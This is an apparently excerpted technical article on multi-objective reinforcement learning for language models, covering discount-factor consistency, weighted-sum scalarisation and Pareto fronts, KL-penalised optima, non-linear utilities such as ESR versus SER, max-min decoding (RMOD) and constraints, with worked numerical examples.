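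| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onward. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

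The theorem shows that this problem is not specific to these numbers. It places four requirements on the combined preference:

- Rational choice under uncertainty: the preference satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.
- Dynamic consistency: today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches tomorrow's own ranking.
- Pareto indifference: if every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combination.
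- Technical conditions: the method works for any set of individual preferences, and every objective can affect the result.

Each objective must also satisfy the first two requirements on its own. No combined preference can meet all four requirements if the preferences depend only on the current state and there are at least three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two.

The proof compares two ways of evaluating the same choice. The first and third requirements imply that the combined value is a weighted sum, with the same weights w₁ and w₂ in every state. The first two imply a Bellman equation, so the combination has its own discount factor, γ_Σ. Suppose two continuations are available after the next action, and let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which each objective favours one of them. Discounting first and then combining must give the same result as combining first and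 then discounting:

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ_Σ (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

If the continuations are equally good under the first objective, D₁ is zero and the equation requires γ_Σ = γ₂. If they are equally good under the second objective instead, it requires γ_Σ = γ₁. Both conditions can hold only if γ₁ = γ₂. In that case an ordinary weighted sum works, so training with γ = 1 for every objective avoids the conflict.

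Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the weight of objective i is multiplied by γ_i. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after one day play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent now follows its original plan. The state must store only one extra number per objective.

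### What follows for text generation

Applied to text, the remedy needs no extra numbers. This is a derivation from the definitions, not one of Pitis's results. Let t be the number of tokens the model has already written, and let r_i be the reward for objective i. Define the single reward

R(s, a) = Σ_i w_i γ_i^t r_i(s, a)

and apply no further discounting. Adding it up over a response gives

Σ_t R = Σ_i w_i Σ_t γ_i^t r_i

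The inner sum on the right is the discounted return for objective i, so the total is the weighted sum of the discounted returns for every response, and hence for every policy. The theorem still holds, but its weights now change with t. R is Markovian because the token-level state records the time step. If the software erases earlier text, it has to supply the time step separately.

When the work-and-play example is written in this form, play earns 0.5 on the first day and work earns 0.3. On the second day, play earns 0.25 and work earns 0.27, and work earns more from then on. An agent that picks the larger reward each day plays once and then works.

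Ayoub and colleagues use a similar training reward. It discounts correctness by the number of reasoning tokens and leaves formatting undiscounted, with both measured from the start of the response. Yeo and colleagues instead restart the discount at every token, which is the better choice for their repetition penalty. If the discount ran from the start with γ = 0.99, a penalty at token 2,000 would shrink to about two billionths of its size and deter nothing. Restarting the discount keeps the full penalty and concentrates it on nearby tokens. Their γ for repetition therefore works more like λ, because it is used to assign credit and not to make late repetition matter less.

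Consistency requires fixing the weight of every later step at the start of the episode. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship. It is fairly harmless within one response, because nobody's wishes change while the model writes. In a long conversation, however, the customer may become more patient or raise a new concern, and weights fixed at the first message would not reflect that.

Pitis offers two compromises. One resets the weights every N steps, which in a conversation could mean at each new user message. The other, historical discounting, mixes the inherited weights with current ones at every step. He tests it on an agent that at first prefers constant play and gradually comes to prefer occasional play. With fully inherited weights, the agent plays once and works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its first-day preferences. With 90% inherited weights, it plays once, works for 14 days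 and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105 by the same measure. The second plan is worth about 3% less by the agent's first-day preferences, but it fits the agent's later preferences.

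## Weighted sums of rewards and what they can reach

The simplest way to train on a reward vector is to multiply each component by a fixed weight and add the results:

R_w(x, y) = w₁ r₁(x, y) + … + w_d r_d(x, y)

The weights are non-negative and usually sum to 1. They determine how much gain in one objective makes up for a loss in another. With weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on brevity, a gain of 0.10 in correctness makes up for a loss of 0.15 in brevity. Hayes and colleagues mention a case where this fits naturally, in which the objectives are quantities of goods to buy or sell on an open market and the weights are the prices per unit.

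Weighted sums are popular because they commute with expectation:

E[ Σ_i w_i r_i ] = Σ_i w_i E[ r_i ]

As with value functions, combining the scores before or after averaging gives the same result. The algorithm receives only one number per response, so PPO, GRPO or any other single-reward method works unchanged. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the objective for language models as a weighted sum of rewards, with one shared penalty for moving away from the reference model.

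### Weights as a direction

We can plot each policy as a point, with average correctness on the horizontal axis and average brevity on the vertical axis. The weights give an arrow from the origin to (w₁, w₂). All points with the same weighted sum lie on a line at right angles to this arrow, and sliding the line in the arrow's direction raises the sum. The optimum is the last attainable point the line touches.

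In the running example, the four responses have these weighted sums:

| Weight on correctness | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

B scores 0.40 with any weights. The scores of A and C always average 0.50, so at least one of them is 0.50 or more. So no weights select B, even though no single response dominates it. On the plot, B lies below the straight line from A to C, in a part of the front that the literature calls concave or non-convex.

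With weight w on correctness, the best achievable weighted sum is the larger of 0.1 + 0.8w and 0.9 − 0.8w. Its graph is a V with its lowest point at w = 0.5. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the best value is always convex and piecewise linear in the weights. The optimal policy stays the same along each straight piece and switches at the corners. In this example, the optimal policy is C when w is below 0.5 and A when w is above 0.5.

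### The claim about concave fronts

Papers on language models often treat it as proven that weighted sums with fixed weights cannot cover non-convex regions of the Pareto front. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that they "provably" fail to do so and cites the surveys by Roijers and Hayes. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim and cites Lu, Wang and colleagues. The claim also appears in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the limitation "well-established".

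These papers state the claim without a condition that Hayes and colleagues include. If policies may choose at random, finding one optimal policy for each choice of weights is enough, because mixtures of those policies make up the rest of the Pareto front.

B shows why, because the even mixture of A and C, with averages of (0.5, 0.5), dominates it. So does any mixture in which A's share is between 37.5% and 62.5%. B is on the Pareto front of single responses but not on that of average rewards, and these training algorithms maximise average rewards. Li, Qian and colleagues, for instance, define their goal as a stochastic policy with high expected returns.

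### Why every Pareto-optimal average is optimal for some weights

The general argument has two steps. The first shows that the attainable averages form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two attainable points is also attainable. Take two policies, π and π′, with average reward vectors V and V′, and a number λ between 0 and 1. Define a third policy by

π_λ(y | x) = λ π(y | x) + (1 − λ) π′(y | x)

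These probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. Average reward is linear in them, so the new policy's average reward is λV + (1 − λ)V′. As λ goes from 0 to 1, this average covers the line segment from V′ to V. The same λ works for every prompt, so the formula still holds after averaging over prompts.

A language model can reproduce a random choice between π and π′ even though it can't toss a coin before it writes and remember the result. Any distribution over responses can be written as a series of next-token probabilities. The text so far is evidence of which policy would have written it, so the model can weight the two policies' next-token probabilities accordingly. Suppose π opens with "Sunlight" 90% of the time, π′ does so 10% of the time, and λ is 0.5. The mixture opens with "Sunlight" half the time. After that word, its next-token probabilities are 0.9 times those of π plus 0.1 times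 those of π′.

In the running example, the attainable averages fill a triangle with corners at A, C and D. B lies inside it, halfway between D and the midpoint of the line from A to C.

The second step takes a Pareto-optimal average v and considers all vectors that beat v on every objective. None of them is attainable. They form a convex set, as do the attainable averages, and a standard theorem says that a flat surface separates two convex sets that do not meet. In terms of weights, there is a nonzero w such that

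w · u ≥ w · z

for every vector u that beats v and every attainable z. No component of w can be negative, because u can be as large as one likes in that component, which would push the left side below any bound. Letting u shrink towards v then gives w · v ≥ w · z. So v has the highest weighted sum of all attainable averages, and dividing w by its total makes the weights sum to 1.

If every weight is positive, any policy that maximizes the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. If some weights are zero, a maximizing policy may not be Pareto-optimal. For example, with all the weight on correctness, a fifth response with scores (0.9, 0) would tie with A, even though A dominates it.

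In general decision processes the state may not record the history, so the first step needs a different proof. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, prove it for discounted processes with finitely many states and actions and no time limit, using stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. The result can be seen from the occupancy measure, which is the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its count. Averaging two policies' counts gives the counts of a third policy, which chooses actions in each state in proportion to the averages. According to Lu, Herman and Yu, researchers thought weighted sums were too weak mainly because they had assumed for more than a decade that the attainable values had irregular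 shapes.

Convexity also means that a policy that can change freely can always be improved by a small step, unless it is already Pareto optimal. Shifting 1% of the probability from B to an even mixture of A and C raises both averages from 0.4 to 0.401. Lu, Herman and Yu prove a similar result for general processes, but the improving step may have to change the policy in several states at once. In their two-state example, changing the policy in either state alone helps one objective and hurts the other, while changing it in both can improve both objectives from a given starting state. A neural network's policy can change only in ways that its parameters allow, so training may still stall at a Pareto-stationary point.

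### Where the limitation is real

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) asks whether a suitable scalarisation can find every Pareto-optimal policy in a given class. Weighted sums can do this for the class of all random policies, but may miss some Pareto-optimal policies in smaller classes.

The best-known such class is the deterministic policies. If the model must always give the same response to a prompt, only A, B, C and D are available. B is then Pareto-optimal, but no choice of weights selects it. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, state the condition correctly and add that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability. Hayes and colleagues give the example of patients who would object to a random choice of medicine. A language model becomes deterministic when the software always picks the most probable token.

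Even then, the gap may be small when training covers many prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts each offer the same four kinds of response. A deterministic policy can answer some of them as A does and the rest as C does, which changes average correctness in steps of 0.0008. With real prompts, shortening the answer also reduces correctness more for some than for others. As the weight on brevity rises, the optimum can switch to short answers on easy questions first and on hard ones later, so the averages change gradually even though each answer changes abruptly.

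Limited capacity can also create gaps, because the proof assumes that the model can represent every mixture. For example, a tiny model might have to pick the more correct continuation with the same probability q after either opening. It cannot mix only A and C, since A requires the more correct continuation after "Sunlight" and C the less correct one after "Ocean". Its best balanced policy opens with "Sunlight" two thirds of the time and sets q to one third, for averages of (0.433, 0.433). No policy this model can represent dominates that point. But maximizing a weighted sum never selects it, because its weighted sum is 0.433 for any weights and either A or C always gives at least 0.5.

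*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) finds the same problem in linear models that share one small layer among several prediction tasks. With three tasks and a single shared dimension, the attainable errors form several intersecting surfaces, and weighted sums miss a balanced optimum where the surfaces meet. These are supervised regression models, and nobody has shown how large the effect is in a language model with billions of parameters.

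A language model's average rewards are a non-convex function of its parameters, which Lu, Wang and colleagues give as another reason for doubting fixed weights. But the set of attainable rewards can still be convex. For example, if a single parameter controls the share of A in a mixture of A and C through an S-shaped curve, the rewards are a non-convex function of that parameter but still cover the straight line between A and C. The non-convexity does make optimisation harder, because training may stop at a poor point whatever the weights are. That would be a reason to change the weights during training, separate from the shape of the front.

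Ties are a more common difficulty. The policy that averages (0.5, 0.5) is optimal only when the weights are exactly equal, and then it ties with A, C and every other mixture of the two. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that almost all choices of weights lead to a corner of the attainable set, that most algorithms favour deterministic policies anyway, and that even the right weights may give any of the tied policies.

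Policy gradients do not treat tied responses equally either. Suppose the model has one adjustable score (logit) per response and starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for A, B, C and D. At equal weights the average reward is 0.47, so A and C both have an advantage of 0.03. The exact gradient for each logit is the response's probability times its advantage, which is 0.018 for A and 0.006 for C. A's logit therefore rises three times as fast as C's, although both earn the same reward. A's lead over C grows until the probabilities of B and D are close to zero, and the final mixture depends on the starting probabilities. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of variety to the objective of maximising expected return, and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing it.

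The limitation also matters when people care about each response separately. An even mixture of A and C doesn't help a user who needs one answer that is both fairly correct and fairly short, which is a reason to use non-linear rules. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* also objects that a weighted sum lets a gain in helpfulness offset a violation of safety or privacy. This objection applies whatever the shape of the front. Raising the weight on safety increases the gain in helpfulness needed to offset a violation, but a large enough gain would still offset it.

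### The optimum with a KL penalty

A KL penalty removes the ties. For one prompt, the objective becomes

Σ_y π(y) R_w(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Define a target policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( Σ_i w_i r_i(y) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the formula behind DPO, with a weighted sum in place of the single reward. Taking logarithms gives R_w(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When this replaces R_w in the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

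β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity, while *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gets the same policy by setting derivatives to zero.

With a uniform reference, equal weights and β = 0.1, the exponents for A, B, C and D are 5, 4, 5 and 3. The exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6, 148.4 and 20.1, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.05. A and C now have equal probability wherever training starts, because their rewards and reference probabilities are equal. The average scores are (0.474, 0.474), better than B on both objectives but slightly below (0.5, 0.5).

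The coefficient β controls a further trade-off, between the weighted reward and closeness to the reference. At equal weights, average correctness and average brevity are the same for each β:

| β | A | B | C | D | Average of each score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.432 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.474 | 0.21 |
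| 0.02 | 0.498 | 0.003 | 0.498 | 0.00002 | 0.4997 | 0.67 |

With a uniform reference, penalising KL divergence is the same as rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Lu, Herman and Yu prove that adding a term of this kind makes the optimal average rewards unique and continuous in the weights. On four simulated robot tasks, an algorithm with an entropy bonus gave more consistent results across random seeds than earlier methods based on weighted sums. On the one task where they varied the bonus, setting it too high lowered final performance.

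*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the identity holds for general trajectories, which include whole conversations, but the assistant may then be unable to reach the target. The target raises the probability of every high-reward trajectory, including those that owe their reward to luck. In the lamp example, it would make customers more likely to want the lamp that the assistant guessed. The assistant can't control what customers want, so it can only get as close to the target as its own choices allow.

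### A geometric mean of specialists

The same formula relates the combined optimum to the policies that would be optimal for each reward alone. If π_i* is the optimum for reward i, with the same reference and the same β, then r_i / β equals log(π_i* / π_ref) plus a constant. Putting this into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − Σ_i w_i) × Π_i π_i*(y)^(w_i)

When the weights sum to 1, the reference drops out and π* is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists, rescaled to sum to 1. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general version that covers other divergences and uses it to combine separately trained models as they generate text.

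At β = 0.1, the correctness specialist writes A with probability 0.9905 and C with probability 0.0003, and the brevity specialist has these two probabilities swapped. Both write B with probability 0.0067 and D with probability 0.0025. The geometric means of the two specialists' probabilities are 0.0181 for A and C, 0.0067 for B and 0.0025 for D. Rescaling them to sum to 1 again gives 0.40 for A and C, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for D.

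B is about 22 times as likely under the combined policy as under either specialist. This is because each specialist gives the other's most likely response a very low probability, and one very low probability is enough to make a geometric mean small. An ordinary average of the specialists would keep B at 0.7% and score higher on both objectives, at about 0.499 each. But it is much further from the reference policy, so its penalised objective is 0.435, compared with 0.453 for the geometric mean.

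### Why weights are hard to choose

A weight is meaningful only relative to the units of its reward. If the scorer rated brevity from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, equal weights would have the same effect as weights of 0.09 on correctness and 0.91 on brevity under the old scale, and C would easily score highest.

Reward models make this worse because their unit depends on how consistently people choose between responses. In the standard preference model, a difference of one point means that people prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. An objective on which people agree about trivial differences can therefore have larger scores than one on which they disagree about serious ones.

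With a KL penalty, the total of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Giving both objectives a weight of 1 instead of 0.5 doubles the reward, which has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) puts a KL term inside each reward, so scaling all the weights together scales the penalty too and leaves the balance between reward and penalty unchanged.

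When rewards are correlated, a weighted sum can count the same quality more than once. Suppose developers add a "thoroughness" score that matches the correctness score on every response, and weight correctness, brevity and thoroughness equally. Correctness then has an effective weight of two thirds. At β = 0.1, average brevity falls from 0.47 to 0.18, although the developers never decided to make brevity matter less. Ghari and colleagues warn that combining rewards can produce very uneven results when a few objectives conflict with a larger group of similar ones.

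Even with comparable units and independent rewards, outcomes do not move in proportion to the weights. At β = 0.1, the running example gives these averages:

| Weight on correctness | Average correctness | Average brevity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 0.6 | 0.703 | 0.256 |
| 0.7 | 0.825 | 0.153 |
| 0.8 | 0.871 | 0.118 |
| 0.9 | 0.888 | 0.107 |
| 1.0 | 0.895 | 0.103 |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.35 to average correctness, but raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 adds only 0.07. A smaller β makes the change sharper. At β = 0.02, moving the weight from 0.50 to 0.52 raises A's share from 50% to 83%. Evenly spaced weights therefore produce unevenly spaced policies. *SURF* (2026) calls this a geometric sampling bias and corrects it by choosing the weights adaptively.

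The direction of the change is more predictable than its size. Let V be the optimal average for weights w, and V′ the optimal average for weights w′. Each is at least as good as the other under its own weights, and adding the two inequalities gives

(w − w′) · (V − V′) ≥ 0

The KL terms cancel in the addition, so the result holds with or without the penalty. For two objectives whose weights sum to 1, raising the weight on correctness can therefore never reduce average correctness relative to average brevity. However, real training does not reach the exact optimum, and changing the weights can have little effect. When Lu, Wang and colleagues lowered the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25 and raised the weight on conciseness from 0.25 to 0.375, the average length in their fixed-weight GRPO runs fell only from 701 to 650 tokens, and accuracy hardly changed.

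## Non-linear rules and the point at which they are applied

A weighted sum gives an extra 0.1 of brevity the same value whether a response already scores 0.1 or 0.9 for brevity. Many preferences do not work this way. For example, a user may have little use for a response that does very badly on either of two scores, and the simplest utility function with this property is the lower of the two. Because this function is not linear, the result depends on whether a developer applies it to single steps, finished responses or averages over many responses.

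### Steps, responses and averages

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three options side by side. In the formulas below, r_t is the reward vector at step t, G is the return vector of one response, and u is the utility function.

| u applies to | Objective | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Each step's reward | E[ Σ_t γ^t u(r_t) ] | Returns of scalarised rewards |
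| Each response's return | E[ u(G) ] | Expected scalarised return (ESR) |
| The average return | u( E[G] ) | Scalarised expected return (SER) |

If u is a weighted sum, all three are equal, because a weighted sum commutes with both addition and averaging. Only linear utilities guarantee this. With the lower of correctness and brevity as the utility, two policies from the running example already change places:

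| Policy | Average of the lower scores (ESR) | Lower of the average scores (SER) |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A and C, half the time each | 0.1 | 0.5 |

B is the best choice when the rule is applied to each response, but the mixture is best when the rule is applied to the average scores. No policy can do better than 0.5 in the second case, because the two scores of any response add up to at most 1.

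The per-step rule gives the same result as the per-response rule here, since both scores arrive with the end marker and every earlier step has a utility of zero. The results would differ if the scores arrived at different times. If B received its correctness score one token before its brevity score, the two steps would have rewards of (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4). Each step would have a utility of 0, but the whole response would still have a utility of 0.4.

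For concave utilities, such as the lower of two scores, ESR never exceeds SER. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* that a policy can be optimal under SER and have an ESR of zero. If A scored (1, 0) and C scored (0, 1), the even mixture would still have an SER of 0.5, but every reader would get a response with a utility of zero.

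Convex utilities reverse the inequality. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) compares two lotteries using the sum of squared returns as the utility. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and the second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The first lottery scores higher under SER, 18 to 12.02, but the second scores higher under ESR, 19.4 to 19.

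The choice between SER and ESR depends on who experiences the outcome. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a power plant with a pollution limit. If the limit covers the whole year, good days can offset bad ones, so SER fits. If the plant pays a fine for every day over the limit, ESR fits. ESR also fits a person who asks a model one question, because good answers to other questions don't make up for a bad answer to theirs.

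### How the choice changes training

When the scores arrive at the end, the per-response rule is an ordinary problem with one reward. The training software computes u from the finished response's scores and passes the result to PPO or GRPO. For a given prompt the objective is

J = Σ_y π(y | x) u(R(x, y))

This is linear in the policy's probabilities, so some single response is always optimal. In the example, the rewards are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and subtracting their mean gives advantages of −0.125, +0.175, −0.125 and +0.075. Gated rewards, which count one objective only if another passes a test, are per-response rules of the same kind.

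With a uniform reference and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy under this reward writes B 68% of the time. Its expected lower score is 0.35, compared with 0.15 under an equally weighted sum. This balance reduces both average correctness and average brevity from 0.47 under the sum to 0.38.

Under the average rule, no response has a fixed reward of its own, because the value of one more A depends on how often the model writes C. There is still a simple policy gradient. Let V_i be the average return on objective i. By the chain rule,

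∇u(V) = Σ_i g_i ∇V_i = E[ ( Σ_i g_i R_i(x, y) ) ∇log π(y | x) ], where g_i = ∂u/∂V_i

This is the policy gradient of a weighted sum whose weights are the slopes of the utility at the current averages. Suppose the utility is the product of the two averages, and the model almost always writes A or B, each about equally often. The averages are then close to 0.65 for correctness and 0.25 for brevity. The slope for each objective is the other objective's average, so correctness gets a weight of 0.25 and brevity 0.65. With these weights, A, B, C and D score 0.29, 0.36, 0.61 and 0.27, so the weighting favours C.

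As C becomes more common, average brevity rises and the weights move closer together, until they are equal at the even mixture of A and C. If the share of A then drifts upwards, average brevity falls, its weight rises, and the update favours C again. Fixed equal weights do not correct such a drift, because they score every mixture of A and C the same.

The lower of two averages is harder to train on than their product. Its derivative is 1 with respect to the lower average and 0 with respect to the higher one, so all the weight jumps from one objective to the other whenever the averages cross. The algorithm also has to estimate the averages that determine the weights. Estimates from a small batch make the weights noisy, while a running average over many batches is slow to reflect changes.

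### What the state has to record

With a non-linear utility, the best next action can depend on rewards the agent has already collected. Peng and colleagues give an example in which the utility is the product of two total rewards, and the agent can go on to earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If we consider only future rewards, (1, 1) looks better, because its product is 1 instead of 0. But if the agent has already earned (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the products are 11 and 100, so (10, 0) is better.

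The ordinary Bellman equation fails here because it values the future separately from the past. Peng and colleagues repair it by adding the accrued reward G and the number of remaining steps n to the state:

V(s, G, n) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′, G + γ^k r(s, a), n − 1), with V(s, G, 0) = u(G)

Here k is the number of steps already taken. The paper's example is a taxi that should serve two neighbourhoods fairly. The taxi needs the extra record because which neighbourhood it has already served cannot be determined from its location.

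A language model usually does not need the accumulated reward G added to its state, because the token-level state contains the whole text. If a program can compute the past rewards from that text, the state already determines G. This fails if the software erases earlier turns, if a judge's scores are partly random, or if a reward depends on something outside the text, such as a customer's private rating. Even when the state determines G, a value network has to work it out from the text, and supplying G as a separate input may make that easier.

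Accrued reward is not enough for the average rule when transitions are random. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studies a small task called Space Traders, in which a ship flies to another planet and back. On each leg, the ship can take an indirect route that always succeeds, take a direct route with a 90% chance of success, or teleport with an 85% chance. The aim is to minimise average time while completing at least 88% of missions.

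The best plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average. A learner that considers only the return leg from the far planet would instead return directly, because that is faster and its 90% success rate seems to meet the 88% target. That choice forces it to fly out indirectly to keep the whole mission's success rate above 88%, which raises the average time to 19.9. The learner lacks information about missions that failed before reaching the planet, and no record of the current mission can supply it. The policy gradient above avoids this problem because its weights come from averages over all episodes.

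### Several timescales in one problem

Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can require all three points of application. A company may care about the average time it takes to fill an order, but also about the few customers who wait so long that they write bad reviews. Radiation therapy has to limit the damage in each session while delivering a sufficient total dose.

Their numerical example is a company that assigns three workers to three tasks every day for 30 days. The tasks release 70, 25 and 10 units of a toxic substance, and the workers' skills reduce their exposure by 75%, 60% and 20%. The utilities drop steeply around a dose of 25 per day and 400 per month. The researchers trained one algorithm for each rule, and a fourth on the product of the daily, monthly and long-run utilities:

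- The daily rule kept workers on the tasks that matched their skills.
- The monthly rule rotated them, so that all three stayed near 400.
- The long-run average rule protected the two most skilled workers and gave up on the third.
- The combined rule did the same, and even more strongly.

The contrast between the monthly and average rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because giving the least skilled worker the most toxic task every day is better than rotating tasks under both rules. Under the monthly utility, this schedule scores about 1.98 out of 3 in nearly every month, while the rotating schedule scores about 1.5 because a worker exactly at the limit counts as 0.5. The algorithm for the monthly rule failed to find the better schedule. The daily rule does favour a different schedule, because matching skills to tasks gives average doses of 17.5, 10 and 8, all below 25.

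Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, and the arithmetic supports this. If the workers are to stay at 400 per month, they can handle about 53, 33 and 17 units per day, or 103 in total, but the tasks release 105. The everyday examples support the case for several timescales more strongly than this experiment does.

### Distance to an ideal point

The Chebyshev rule measures how far a response falls short of an ideal point z, usually made up of the best score on each objective, and looks only at the largest weighted shortfall:

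d(y) = max_i w_i (z_i − R_i(y))

The best response has the smallest d. In the example, the ideal point is (0.9, 0.9). With both weights at 1, A and C have a distance of 0.8, B has 0.5 and D has 0.6, so the rule picks B, which no weighted sum can pick. If the weights are w for correctness and 1 − w for brevity, the rule picks B when w is between about 0.38 and 0.62, C when w is lower and A when w is higher.

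The rule can select any Pareto-optimal response that falls short of the ideal on every objective. If each weight is 1 divided by that response's shortfall on the corresponding objective, all its weighted shortfalls equal 1. Any response with a smaller distance would then have a smaller shortfall on every objective and so dominate the Pareto-optimal response, which is impossible.

One defect is that dominated responses can tie for first place. A response with scores of (0.6, 0.4) would dominate B but have the same distance, because brevity determines the maximum for both. Adding a small multiple of the weighted sum breaks such ties. The result of this rule also depends on where it is applied. If it is applied to averages, the even mixture of A and C has a distance of 0.4 and beats B.

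### Max-min and robust decoding

The max-min rule maximises the lowest score, min_i R_i, and is the utility from the start of this section. In the example, it gives the same ranking of responses as the equally weighted Chebyshev rule because the ideal point has the same value on both objectives.

The rule needs scores with comparable units and zero points. If brevity ran from 0 to 10, correctness would be the lower score for every response and A would win. If the scorer added 0.5 to every correctness score, C would win, with 0.6 as the lower of its two scores. A weighted sum is also sensitive to units, but adding a constant to one objective never changes how it ranks the responses. The zero point of an ordinary reward model is arbitrary, so using its raw scores in a max-min rule makes little sense without calibration.

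Applied to averages, max-min is a game between the policy and an opponent who chooses the weights:

max_π min_i V_i = max_π min_w Σ_i w_i V_i

The two sides are equal because the opponent can do no better than put all the weight on the lowest average, and because the order of the maximum and minimum can be swapped, since the attainable averages form a convex set. In the example, the opponent chooses equal weights, where the best weighted sum reaches its lowest value, 0.5. This is the bottom of the V from the previous section.

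Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, play this game while the model writes. Their method, RMOD, leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and trains one value function per objective. At each step:

1. The model proposes several candidate continuations, each a block of tokens.
2. The value functions predict every candidate's final score on each objective.
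3. The software solves a small convex problem for the worst-case weights, with a KL penalty for departing from the original model.
4. It keeps the candidate with the highest sum under those weights and moves on to the next block.

Shorter blocks bring this rule about averages closer to a rule about single responses. Suppose the candidates are A, B, C and D. If each block is a complete response, the worst-case weights are equal, so the software keeps A or C, whose lower score is only 0.1. If each block is one word, the openings "Sunlight" and "Ocean" tie at the first step. After "Sunlight", brevity has the lower score for any mixture of A and B, so it gets all the weight and the software picks B. After "Ocean", correctness gets all the weight and the software picks D. The lower score is then 0.4 or 0.3.

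The experiments agree with this. Son and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a dataset of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored each response individually, counting a win when the lower of its two rewards exceeded the lower reward of the original model's response. The win rate rose as they shortened the blocks from 256 tokens to 16. They attribute the rise to shorter blocks allowing larger departures from the original model, which may well be part of the explanation.

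With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rates were:

| Method | Win rate on the lower score |
|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses | 57.9% |
| Same decoding with equal weights | 57.6% |
| GRPO with equal weights | 54.6% |
| DPO with equal weights | 52.8% |

The lead over equal weights is 1.5 points. If the judge scored all 1,024 test prompts, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so this result alone does not establish an advantage. The differences in reward-model scores were larger. On a second dataset with five objectives, decoding with equal weights lowered safety while improving the others, whereas RMOD raised safety, the worst-scoring objective. RMOD also did better in a third test with up to ten objectives, though both methods got worse as the number of objectives grew.

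Solving for the weights added little time. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, and equal-weight decoding took 3.14. A model that generates only one candidate took 0.32 seconds, so the fine-tuned model in the second row keeps most of the measured gain in about a tenth of the time.

### Constraints and multipliers

People often find a limit easier to state than a weight. Suppose a developer wants the highest correctness subject to a brevity of at least 0.4. If the limit applies to every response, only B and C qualify, and B is the best choice, with a correctness of 0.4. If it applies to the average, the best policy writes A 62.5% of the time and C otherwise, which gives an average brevity of 0.4 and an average correctness of 0.6. However, every A has a brevity of 0.1, so 62.5% of the responses fall below the limit.

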